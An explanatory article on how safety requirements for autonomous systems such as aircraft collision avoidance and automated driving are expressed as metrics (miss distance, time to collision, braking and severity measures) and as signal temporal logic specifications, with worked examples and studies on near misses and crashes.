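# Turning safety requirements for autonomous systems into metrics and true-or-false specifications

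## What is being judged when an autonomous system is tested for safety?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions with little human intervention. Examples include driving programs, warehouse robots, cockpit systems that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before such a system goes into service, its developers (and often a regulator) want evidence that it is safe. Much of that evidence comes from watching it run in simulation and in the real world.

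Someone then has to decide whether each run was safe. A requirement such as "do not collide" is too vague for this because it leaves open how close is too close, and at which moment. Engineers make it precise with either a metric, which is a rule for computing a number from the run, or a specification, which is a statement that is either true or false of the run. Both apply to runs, so we first need to define what a run consists of.

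### The system and its surroundings

The system under test is the part whose safety is in question. Its environment is everything it interacts with, including other vehicles, people, weather and the noise in its own sensors. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) points out that safety requirements generally concern the two together. Its example is a rule that the test vehicle must not hit pedestrians. Testers can't check this by inspecting the vehicle alone, so they have to run the vehicle and pedestrians as one combined system.

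The tester partly chooses where the system ends and the environment begins. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives the pilots an instruction such as "descend" when another aircraft comes too close. If the system under test is the software, the pilots belong to the environment, and the test must assume something about how they behave. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that TCAS assumes the pilot responds after five seconds, while the designers of its successor, ACAS X, treated the delay as random. Tests in which pilots always follow TCAS advisories would never produce a case like the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. According to the same work, the pilots of one aircraft followed air traffic control instructions that conflicted with their TCAS advisory.

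Disturbances are things in the environment that vary from one run to the next, such as a gust, a slow pilot, another car's lane change or a bad sensor reading. Katz and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the aircraft will do next from uncertainty about where they are now, which comes from imperfect sensing. The second kind can cause an accident even when nothing outside the cockpit behaves oddly. In a case study in the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a series of observation errors is enough to lead a controller into a collision. Corso and colleagues hold the system and the rules of the environment fixed, so the disturbances alone determine what happens, and testers can replay a failure by feeding in the same disturbances again.

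A trajectory records the state of the system and its environment at each time step of one run, together with the action the system took. It is usually written as $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$.

### A head-on encounter

Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray work through a small aircraft problem in *Policy Validation*, chapter 14 of their textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022). An intruder approaches head on at a constant closing speed. Four quantities make up the state: the height $h$ of the system's own aircraft relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time left until the two aircraft pass. Once a second the system chooses between no advisory, a climb at 5 m/s and a descent at 5 m/s. If the two aircraft are less than 50 m apart in height when they pass, the run counts as a collision. (The textbook also attaches penalties to collisions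 and to changes of advisory, which matter once several objectives go into one score.)

A companion page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives the dynamics. Each second, the height changes by the current vertical rate. The vertical rate then moves towards the advised rate by at most 1 m/s, and a random disturbance adds −2, 0 or +2 m/s with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

The system also needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The simplest policy in the chapter issues an advisory whenever the height difference is under 50 m and fewer than 30 seconds remain. It advises a climb if the aircraft is above the intruder and a descent otherwise.

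This is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the aircraft is 48 m above the intruder, in level flight, with three seconds to go. The simple policy advises a climb. Here are two of the runs that can follow, one without any disturbance and one with a single downward gust in the first second:

| Seconds left | Calm run: height, vertical rate | Gust run: height, vertical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 m, 0 m/s | 48 m, 0 m/s |
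| 2 | 48 m, +1 m/s | 48 m, −1 m/s |
| 1 | 49 m, +2 m/s | 47 m, 0 m/s |
| 0 | 51 m, +3 m/s | 47 m, +1 m/s |

The system did the same thing in both runs, and one of them ended in a collision.

### How likely is a run?

Since the same policy can produce both outcomes, a judgement of the system has to take account of how often each trajectory occurs. *Policy Validation* gives the probability of a trajectory as

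$$P(\tau) = b(s_1)\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $b(s_1)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_1$, and $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of moving to the next state given the current state and action. The product runs over all the steps and has no factor for the actions because the policy fixes them; a policy that chose actions at random would add one. The formula assumes that the current state includes everything relevant about the past, which is why the previous advisory is part of the state.

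With the start fixed as above, the calm run has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The gust run has probability 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, so it is half as likely.

When states vary continuously, the factors are probability densities, and it is easier to add their logarithms than to multiply them. In one of the chapter's exercises, a system starts at 6.0 and takes an action that should bring it to about 14.2, with a standard deviation of 5, but it lands at 1.4. The log-likelihood of the three-state trajectory is −11.18, and that jump contributes −5.8 of it. Comparing the terms in the sum shows which step was unusual, which helps someone decide whether a failure found in simulation is worth worrying about.

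The textbook simply specifies $b$ and $T$. Runs start 40 seconds from the intruder, with the aircraft anywhere from 200 m below it to 200 m above it and a vertical rate between −10 and +10 m/s. (The chapter's text swaps these two ranges, but its plots have them right.) For real systems, the distribution has to come from data or expert judgement. Katz and colleagues describe how aviation researchers build an encounter model, which is a probabilistic model of how aircraft behave near one another. For the models that preceded ACAS X, the researchers searched nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States for encounters, extracted the relevant variables, and fitted a joint distribution to them. They needed a joint distribution because the variables depend on each other. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, and a model without that link would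 generate encounters that rarely happen.

### One number, or true and false

Metrics and specifications are both functions of the trajectory $\tau$. A metric $f(\tau)$ returns a real number, and a specification $\psi(\tau)$ returns true or false. A failure is any trajectory for which the specification returns false.

For the aircraft, the obvious metric is the miss distance, the height difference at the moment of passing, and the obvious specification is "the miss distance is at least 50 m". The gust run has a miss distance of 47 m and violates the specification. The calm run has 51 m and satisfies it. The two runs get opposite results even though their miss distances differ by 4 m. A direct collision would get the same result as the gust run, "false".

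Real specifications look much like this one. Corso and colleagues give the example of a specification that two aircraft must never have a near mid-air collision, which means being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same moment. They write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Writing a formal specification is harder for software agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate them, identifies a gap in stating, in a form that a machine can check, what an agent may, must and must not do.

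(The vocabulary is not uniform. In many industrial settings, as *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes, engineers call such a statement a "requirement" and keep the word "specification" for a high-level model of the software.)

A single run yields a single value. Across all runs the metric has a distribution, and in the three-second example it is possible to write out the whole thing. Only the first two disturbances affect the final height, which leaves nine combinations and seven possible miss distances:

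| Miss distance | 45 m | 47 m | 49 m | 51 m | 53 m | 55 m | 57 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% | 25% | 18.75% | 12.5% | 6.25% |

Three summaries of such a distribution come up constantly:

- The expected value, or mean, is the average over all runs, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 51 m.
- The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 10 m². Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3.2 m.
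- A quantile is the level that a stated share of runs falls at or below. The 5% quantile here is 45 m, because the worst 6.25% of runs end there.

The specification is summarized by the failure probability, which is 37.5% here, the sum of the three columns below 50 m. This is also an expected value, because it equals the average score when each failed run scores 1 and every other run scores 0. The mean miss distance is therefore above 50 m even though more than a third of the runs are collisions.

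The 37.5% failure probability reflects the starting conditions as well as the policy. Without any advisory, every miss distance in the table would be 3 m smaller and the failure probability would be 62.5%. Climbing is the aircraft's best option from that start, so no policy could get below 37.5%. The same effect appears in the chapter's full problem, where even the optimal policy cannot avoid a collision from some states with little time left, because the aircraft's acceleration is limited. From the 40-second starts, collisions under the optimal policy are rare. A failure probability therefore describes a system under a particular distribution of conditions, and it means little unless that distribution is also given.

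### Bad events and good events

Some requirements, such as "no collision", forbid an event. Others require one, for example that the aircraft returns to its planned altitude after the manoeuvre. Computer scientists call the first type a safety property, meaning that a certain bad event never happens, and the second a liveness property, meaning that a certain good event eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms for computer programs in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). By his own account, he took them from Petri nets, a way of modelling processes that run side by side.

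The difference matters for testing because a single run can disprove a safety property but not a liveness property. The gust run disproves the claim "this system never collides". Nothing that happens later can change that, and anyone can replay the run to check. No run can do the same for "the aircraft eventually returns to its altitude", because an aircraft that has not returned after ten minutes might return in the eleventh. Corso and colleagues note that showing a violation of a liveness property takes a formal argument, whereas a concrete counterexample is enough for a safety property.

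Adding a deadline to a demand for a good event makes it a safety property in the technical sense, because a finite run can then violate it. One of their specifications requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. If the 100 seconds pass without an arrival, the recorded run violates the specification, even though being late may harm nobody. Testers can only watch for a finite time, so they have good reason to put deadlines on whatever they want to see happen. A car that never leaves its garage satisfies "do not collide", so they also have good reason to require events such as reaching a goal.

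One run can refute a safety property, but collision-free runs cannot prove it while some disturbances remain untested.

### Verification and validation

The two terms for this activity, verification and validation, are easy to confuse. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished them with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" NASA makes much the same distinction in its systems engineering guidance, where verification proves that a product conforms to its requirements.

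The simple aircraft policy shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. If the software issues exactly the advisories the rule prescribes, verification succeeds. But suppose the aircraft is 100 m below the intruder and climbing at 5 m/s, with 20 seconds left and no disturbances. It is heading for a direct hit. The rule uses only height and time, so it issues nothing until the gap drops below 50 m, with nine seconds left. The aircraft then has to stop climbing before it can descend, and it passes 36 m below the intruder, which counts as a collision. Advising a descent at the start would have left more than 100 m between them. *Policy Validation* finds that this policy is much riskier than the optimal one, partly because it ignores the vertical rate.

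Validation also covers the specification itself. In their textbook on software testing, Pezze and Young say validation includes checking for discrepancies between what people need and what the analysts wrote down. If 50 m is the wrong distance, a system can satisfy the specification on every run and still be dangerous.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Corso and colleagues reserve "formal verification" for proofs that a system is safe under all disturbances, and use "validation" for tests of full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses "verification" for the process that establishes justified confidence in a system, which covers nearly everything. When a developer announces that a system has passed verification or validation, it is worth asking which specification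 it met and over which distribution of runs.

A Stanford University course and a textbook now teach the framework of systems, disturbances, trajectories and specifications. The course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, starts with fitting models and specifying properties, then covers searching for failures and estimating their probability, and ends with formal methods. The textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, follows a similar order and also covers monitoring a system while it runs.

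## How is a safety requirement written as a number?

The head-on aircraft encounter needed only one measurement, the height difference at the moment of passing. Most runs need more. During a ten-minute drive, for example, a car's distance from other objects keeps changing. To describe the whole run with one number, we have to choose what to measure at each moment and how to combine those measurements. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews several dozen measures for road traffic and treats these two choices separately. Any measure that applies to a single moment can become a measure of a whole run if you take its minimum, maximum, mean, sum or a quantile.

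### Reducing a run to one value

Suppose a car should stay at least 10 m behind the vehicle ahead, and a test records the gap once a second for ten seconds. In one run, the gap is 20 m except for one second, when another car cuts in 2 m ahead and then moves on. In another run, the gap is 20 m in the first and last seconds, but the car tailgates at 8 m for the eight seconds between them.

| Reduction | Cut-in run | Tailgating run | Worse run |
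|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap | 2 m | 8 m | Cut-in |
| Final gap | 20 m | 20 m | Tie |
| Mean gap | 18.2 m | 10.4 m | Tailgating |
| Time below 10 m | 1 s | 8 s | Tailgating |
| Sum of shortfalls below 10 m | 8 | 16 | Tailgating |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 64 | 32 | Cut-in |

The minimum is the obvious choice for collisions, because a collision takes only a moment and careful driving afterwards does not undo it. A sum is also reasonable, because each second spent 8 m behind another car is one more second in which that car might brake, so the tailgating run could well be the riskier of the two. The last two rows differ only in an exponent, but that difference reverses the ranking of the two runs. Choosing the exponent means deciding how much worse one large shortfall is than several small ones.

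Traffic engineers use versions of both the fourth and the fifth row. "Time exposed" is the time a measure spends beyond a limit, and "time integrated" also counts how far beyond the limit it goes. Westhofen and colleagues consider the integrated version more accurate, which makes sense because time exposed gives a second just past the limit the same weight as a second just before impact. Both need a limit that someone has to justify. Both also grow with the length of the run. Dividing by the duration fixes that, but then one very dangerous second barely affects the result if the run also includes an hour of empty road. The review does not identify which reduction is best in general and calls for comparative experiments.

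*Policy Validation* explains that if a metric sums a value $f_{\text{step}}(s_t, a_t)$ from each step, the algorithms that evaluate a policy's expected reward can also compute the metric's expected value. A minimum is not such a sum, so analysts either estimate its expected value from simulated runs or add the lowest value so far to the state.

### Distance

Miss distance is the smallest separation between two vehicles during a run:

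$$d_{\min} = \min_t \lVert p_1(t) - p_2(t) \rVert$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their positions. Corso and colleagues say it is commonly used to guide a computer search towards collisions. It requires no forecast because it is calculated directly from the recorded run.

The minimum straight-line distance between two aircraft can be misleading. If they close at 300 m/s and the simulator stores positions once a second, the nearest stored positions can be half a second from the closest approach, so a direct hit may be recorded as a 150 m miss. Straight-line distance also treats all directions alike, while aviation treats horizontal and vertical separation differently. Two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically are in a near mid-air collision, although the straight-line distance between them is 459 feet. If one is 110 feet directly above the other, they are much closer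 but do not count as a near mid-air collision.

Miss distance is a sensible record of how close objects came to each other over a whole run, but distance is a poor measure of danger at a given moment because it does not depend on speed.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the time until two road users touch if both carry on as they are. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972 and calls it the most used metric of its kind. For one car following another,

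$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_1 - v_2}$$

where $d$ is the gap, $v_1$ the speed of the car behind and $v_2$ the speed of the car in front. If the car behind is not faster, the time to collision is infinite.

| Encounter | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping up in a queue | 10 m | 1 m/s | 10 s |
| Approaching slow traffic | 30 m | 15 m/s | 2 s |
| Tailgating, both cars at 30 m/s | 5 m | 0 m/s | Infinite |

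Time to collision ranks these cases in the opposite order from distance. It is clearly the better guide for the first two, but not for the third, where it is infinite because it assumes that both cars hold their speed. The danger in tailgating is that the front car may brake. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind does not react, the cars touch after 1.1 seconds with a speed difference of about 9 m/s.

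One remedy is to add a second measure, time headway, which is the time the rear car needs to reach the front car's present position, here 5/30 or about 0.17 seconds. Several countries use it in driving recommendations and as a threshold for fines. Another remedy is to drop the assumption of constant speed and take the shortest time to collision over everything both drivers could physically do. This measure, which Westhofen and colleagues list as the worst time to collision, is about a second for the tailgating pair if the front car can brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s². However, it causes false alarms. Two cars passing normally on a narrow road also have a very short worst time to collision, since either could swerve.

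Aviation met the same difficulty with aircraft that drift together slowly. The aircraft version of time to collision is $\tau = -r/\dot r$, where $r$ is the range between the aircraft and $\dot r$ its rate of change, negative while they close. Kuchar (2006) sets this beside a modified version that has a distance built in:

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = -\frac{r^2 - \text{DMOD}^2}{r\,\dot r}$$

The modified value is always shorter, and it is zero once the range drops below DMOD. According to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, DMOD rises from 0.2 nautical miles near the ground to 1.1 en route, and the corresponding time threshold rises from 15 to 35 seconds. For two aircraft en route, 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at only 36 knots, the plain formula gives 120 seconds, while the modified one gives 19, well below the 35-second threshold.

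Time to collision is harder to use at junctions. Two cars can cross the same junction a second apart without being on a collision course, and a model that treats each car as a moving point will almost never predict that the two points meet. The time to collision is therefore infinite in many scenes that would frighten an observer.

### Post-encroachment time

For crossing paths, engineers often use the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it:

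$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{entry}}(\text{second}) - t_{\text{exit}}(\text{first})$$

If a cyclist clears a crossing 12.0 seconds into the run and a car enters it at 12.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Like miss distance, it measures what happened in the run and involves no forecast.

That is also a weakness, because if the car brakes violently, stops just short of the cyclist and waits six seconds before moving off, the post-encroachment time is more than six seconds and the near miss looks safe. The measure also does not depend on the road users' speeds. Someone has to mark out the shared area first, which is easy at a crossing but not much use in car following, where the whole lane is shared. Time advantage is a predictive version of the measure. At each moment, it is the difference between the predicted times at which the two road users will reach the crossing point, assuming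 constant velocity.

### How hard would the car have to brake?

A car that decelerates at a constant rate $a$ loses a closing speed $v$ over a distance of $v^2/2a$. Setting that distance equal to the gap gives the deceleration needed to avoid hitting a vehicle that holds its speed:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v_1 - v_2)^2}{2d} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

A higher required deceleration means more danger. The queue in the table needs 0.05 m/s², which is hardly any braking, and the approach to slow traffic needs 3.75 m/s². The second form of the equation shows that, at the same time to collision, a faster approach needs harder braking. A car 2 m from an obstacle at 1 m/s also has a time to collision of 2 seconds, but it needs only 0.25 m/s² to stop.

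How dangerous a required deceleration of 3.75 m/s² is depends on the road surface. The brake threat number divides the required deceleration by the most the car can achieve, so at 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision. For the approach to slow traffic, the number is 0.47 on dry asphalt, where the car can brake at 8 m/s², and 1.9 on ice, where it can brake at perhaps 2 m/s².

The formula assumes that braking starts immediately. If the driver or the software takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks to 15 m and the required deceleration doubles to 7.5 m/s². The formula also leaves out steering, which may be the better way to avoid a collision at high speed and has its own measure, the steer threat number. The formula gives zero for the tailgating pair, for the same reason that their time to collision is infinite.

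### How bad would the collision be?

Everything so far concerns how near a collision is. Severity needs its own measure, and the simplest is impact speed. For a car at speed $v$, a distance $d$ from a pedestrian, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$,

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - v\,t_r)}$$

with zero if the car stops in time. Take a 20 m distance, half a second of reaction time and braking at 8 m/s². At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) the car stops 75 cm short. At 17 m/s (about 61 km/h) it hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s.

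When two vehicles collide, injuries depend more on how abruptly each one's speed changes. This change, delta-v, depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$:

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}(v_2 - v_1)$$

Accident researchers have linked delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, to deaths. A rule by Joksch, which Westhofen and colleagues quote, puts the probability that a two-vehicle collision is fatal at roughly $(\Delta v / 31.74)^4$, with $\Delta v$ in metres per second. If a 1.5-tonne car hits another of the same mass at a closing speed of 15 m/s, its delta-v is 7.5 m/s and the rule gives 0.3%. If it hits a 15-tonne lorry at the same closing speed, its delta-v is 13.6 m/s and the rule gives 3.4%. The delta-v formula assumes that the vehicles meet in line and end up moving together. The fatality rule is invalid above 31.74 m/s, where it gives probabilities over 100%.

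Severity alone is not a useful safety metric because it ignores how likely a collision is. If two equal cars travelling at 25 m/s each collided head-on on a country road, each would have a delta-v of 25 m/s and the chance of a death would be 38%, yet cars routinely pass each other safely at these speeds. Some metrics therefore multiply severity by an estimate of likelihood. One of them, the conflict index, combines the energy of a hypothetical collision with a factor $e^{-\beta\,\text{PET}}$, where $\beta$ must be calibrated to the country, the road layout and the visibility. This calibration makes the metric depend on crash data, which raises the question of how well near misses correlate with crashes.

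### Do near misses predict crashes?

Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, notes that fatalities may occur less than once per 100 million kilometres of human driving, and nobody can drive that far before every software release. Near misses are much more common than fatalities.

In the largest recent test, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The braking data came from cars using Google's Android Auto, and the crash records covered about 1.7 million crashes over ten years. Segments with at least one hard-braking event outnumbered segments with a recorded crash by 18 to 1. In a regression that controlled for traffic volume, segment length, road type, lanes and ramps, segments with more hard braking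 had higher crash rates in both states, and the association was statistically significant.

The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. No single conversion rate from hard braking to crashes would fit both states. The braking data also came from one recent month, so the result mostly reflects lasting features of the road, such as a short merge between two freeways. It doesn't justify comparing two driving programs by how often they brake hard.

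In a similar example from aviation, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters on two nearby helicopter routes from January 2018 to February 2025, with 4,067 within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet. A map of these encounters showed a cluster at the accident site. The radio station KBIA (2025) reported a separate count of 15,214 close-proximity events in 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of these events, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* faults the Federal Aviation Administration for not acting on such data in time.

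The criticism seems fair, but the map also had clusters north and south of the airport, where no collision happened. The counts were good enough to identify places that needed attention, but nobody could have inferred from 348 encounters within 500 feet that there would be one collision rather than none or five. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) makes the general point that near-miss measures in road traffic are reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. There is no agreement on what a time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds implies, because many events below 1.5 seconds end safely.

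Predicting which moments lead to a crash is harder than finding dangerous places. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making this prediction on recordings of ordinary drivers. The first dataset, from 100 instrumented cars that covered about 2 million miles, supplied 180 crashes and near-crashes and 129 safe sequences. The second consisted of crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study. They compared three formula-based measures (a two-dimensional time to collision, time advantage, and an "emergency index" based on the deceleration needed to escape) with their own neural network, which they trained on the first dataset to rank moments by danger. Each measure triggered a warning when it crossed a threshold.

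| Measure | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 | Warning time, 100-Car | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 20% | 48% | 3.29 s | 1.83 s |
| Time advantage | 16% | 56% | 2.94 s | 0.75 s |
| Emergency index | 16% | 55% | 3.45 s | 2.09 s |
| Neural network | 3% | 14% | 4.32 s | 5.96 s |

The false-alarm figures are the average share of safe sequences that set off a warning when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 90% of the dangerous ones. The warning times are the best averages with at least 90% of warnings correct.

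On the second dataset, the formulas would have to warn in about half of the safe sequences to catch nearly all the crashes. The first dataset makes them look better than they are. More than half of its sequences were dangerous, so a device that always warned would be right 58% of the time, and time to collision was right only 65% of the time when it had to catch 90% of the events. The safe sequences were also easy to classify, because the team had removed any with braking above 1.5 m/s². On a real road, where almost every moment is safe, a false-alarm rate of 16% would produce far more false warnings than true ones. The neural network did much better on data it had not trained on, but it is the team's own method and lacks the plain physical meaning of a formula.

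For automated vehicles, the quantity of interest is usually how often the system will crash. Åsljung used a statistical method for rare events to estimate how often collisions happen from data on near-collisions, and found that the estimate depended on the choice of metric. The most credible estimates came from a metric tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable. A time to collision of 2 seconds has no fixed relation to that point, because a car moving at 1 m/s can still stop easily while a fast car on ice cannot.

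## How is a safety requirement written as a true-or-false statement?

A tester needs a specification to decide whether a run with a time to collision of 1.8 seconds passed. Engineers who test physical systems often write specifications in signal temporal logic (STL) rather than English. STL is a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed and separation. According to Corso and colleagues, such languages are less ambiguous than English, and a computer can efficiently evaluate specifications written in them on a recorded run.

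### Statements about one moment

An STL formula starts from predicates. A predicate is a statement that is true or false at a single moment, such as "the horizontal separation is at least 500 feet". If $d_h$ stands for the horizontal separation in feet, this is

$$d_h \geq 500, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d_h - 500 \geq 0$$

The version with zero on the right follows the general form given in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). A function $h$ turns the state into a number, and the predicate is true when $h \geq 0$. Any measure that applies to a single moment can be used, so "the time to collision is at least 2 seconds" is also a predicate.

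Four logical symbols build larger statements out of predicates:

- $\neg A$ ("not A") is true when A is false.
- $A \wedge B$ ("A and B") is true when both are true.
- $A \vee B$ ("A or B") is true when at least one of them is true, which includes the case of both.
- $A \rightarrow B$ ("if A, then B") is false only when A is true and B is false.

### Statements about a whole run

Temporal operators extend a statement about one moment to a stretch of time. The numbers in square brackets set a window, in seconds from now:

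- $\Box_{[a,b]} A$ ("always A") is true if A holds at every moment in the window.
- $\Diamond_{[a,b]} A$ ("eventually A") is true if A holds at one or more moments in the window.
- $A \; \mathcal{U}_{[a,b]} \, B$ ("A until B") is true if B holds at some moment in the window and A holds from now up to that moment.

Many papers use G (globally) for $\Box$ and F (finally) for $\Diamond$. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the start of the run. The logic needs only "until", because "eventually A" means "true until A", and "always A" means "not eventually not A".

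In temporal logic, "until" ($\mathcal{U}$) requires that the second event eventually happens, which a rule written in ordinary language may not. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) cites a European rule that, after a train trip, the emergency brake command must stay in force until the train has come to a standstill and the driver has acknowledged the trip. The obvious translation is "brake $\mathcal{U}$ (standstill $\wedge$ acknowledged)". If the driver never acknowledges the trip, this formula is false even when the brake stays on throughout, as the rule requires. Adding "or the brake stays on forever" fixes this.

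Published definitions of "A until B" differ. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires A to hold only before the moment at which B holds, while *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues) requires A to hold at that moment as well. The statement "the gate is closed until it is open" can be true under the first definition but never under the second, because the gate would have to be closed and open at once.

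### No near mid-air collision

Start with the bad situation at one moment. With $d_v$ for the vertical separation in feet, a near mid-air collision is

$$d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100$$

Put "not" in front, and then require the result at all times. This gives the formula in Corso and colleagues' survey:

$$\Box_{[0,\infty)} \neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$$

If the two separations are never both too small, at least one of them is always large enough, so the same specification can be written without negation as $\Box(d_h \geq 500 \vee d_v \geq 100)$. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Ilia Shevrin and Shahar Maoz tested how well 181 participants understood logical formulas. Removing negation symbols and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most.

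It is easy to get this formula slightly wrong. One slip is to write "or" for "and" inside the brackets, which forbids either separation from being small. Another is to apply "always" to each half separately, as in $\Box(d_h \geq 500) \vee \Box(d_v \geq 100)$. Here are the results for three encounters:

| Encounter | Correct formula | "Or" for "and" | Separate "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude, never closer than 5 miles | True | False | True |
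| Same altitude at first, then one climbs and passes 1,000 feet directly above the other | True | False | False |
| Aircraft pass 450 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically | False | False | False |

With "or", any two aircraft at the same altitude violate the formula, however far apart they are. The version with two "always" operators fails the climbing aircraft because neither separation is large enough for the whole run, although at every moment at least one of them is. Both mistakes make the formula too strict, which a tester will probably notice when harmless runs fail, whereas a formula that is too lenient produces no such failures.

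### Reach the goal within 100 seconds

With $d_{\text{goal}}$ for the distance to the goal in feet, this one is short:

$$\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$$

A car that drives straight through the goal at full speed within the first 100 seconds satisfies $\Diamond_{[0,100]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$. If the car must also stay there for ten seconds, we nest the operators, as in $\Diamond_{[0,100]}\Box_{[0,10]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$. The ten-second stay can start as late as 100 seconds in, so the tester may need to record 110 seconds. Swapping the operators gives $\Box_{[0,100]}\Diamond_{[0,10]}(d_{\text{goal}} < 10)$, which instead requires the car to keep returning to the goal, as on a patrol, with the next visit never more than ten seconds away.

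Most real tasks combine a goal with something to avoid. Lindemann and colleagues use a delivery robot that has to visit region A and then region B while staying out of regions C and D:

$$\Box_{[0,3]}(\neg C \wedge \neg D) \wedge \Diamond_{[1,2]}(A \wedge \Diamond_{[0,1]} B)$$

The robot must be in A at some moment between times 1 and 2, and in B at most one time unit later. It must therefore reach B by time 3, which is also when the ban on C and D ends.

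### A traffic rule

German law says that a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone coming up from behind. Sogokon and colleagues describe how a team led by Albert Rizaldi formalised this and other overtaking rules with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The outline is simple:

$$\Box(\text{changing to left lane} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{endangered})$$

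No sensor measures "endangered", so Rizaldi's team had to give the word a precise meaning before the rule could be checked, a step they called concretisation. For example, we could define a following car as endangered if it is closer than its safe distance. We would then need a formula for safe distance, with assumptions about reaction times and braking. Two teams with different assumptions will get different specifications from the same sentence of law.

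The legal duty to drive with "reasonable care" is vaguer still. Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance systems, proposed an interpretation called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). It consists of five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, with mathematical definitions behind them. Fainekos (2023), in *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, gives an STL version for one car following another:

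$$\Box\big((S \wedge \bigcirc \neg S) \rightarrow \bigcirc P\big)$$

$S$ means that the distance is safe, and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next time step". Whenever the distance is safe now and unsafe at the next step, the proper response $P$ must begin at that next step. During a set response time, the rear car may accelerate no harder than an assumed maximum. After that, it must brake at least at an assumed minimum rate. The requirement to respond ends once the distance is safe again.

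$P$ also requires the front car not to brake harder than an assumed maximum. If the front car brakes harder than that, the formula is false even if the rear car did everything right, so anyone using it to judge the rear car has to check which part failed.

Fainekos argues that "never crash" is too simple a specification, because a test can include another car that leaves the tested one no way to avoid a collision. In one set of 1,000 simulated scenarios, 60% of runs violated the collision avoidance specification but only 23% violated RSS, and 19 runs violated RSS without an accident. Most of the collisions therefore happened in runs that satisfied RSS. That result is useful for deciding who was to blame but less reassuring to a passenger. Sogokon and colleagues note that critics of RSS object to its focus on not causing accidents instead of avoiding them. It seems sensible to check both specifications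 and look closely at the runs that violate only one of them.

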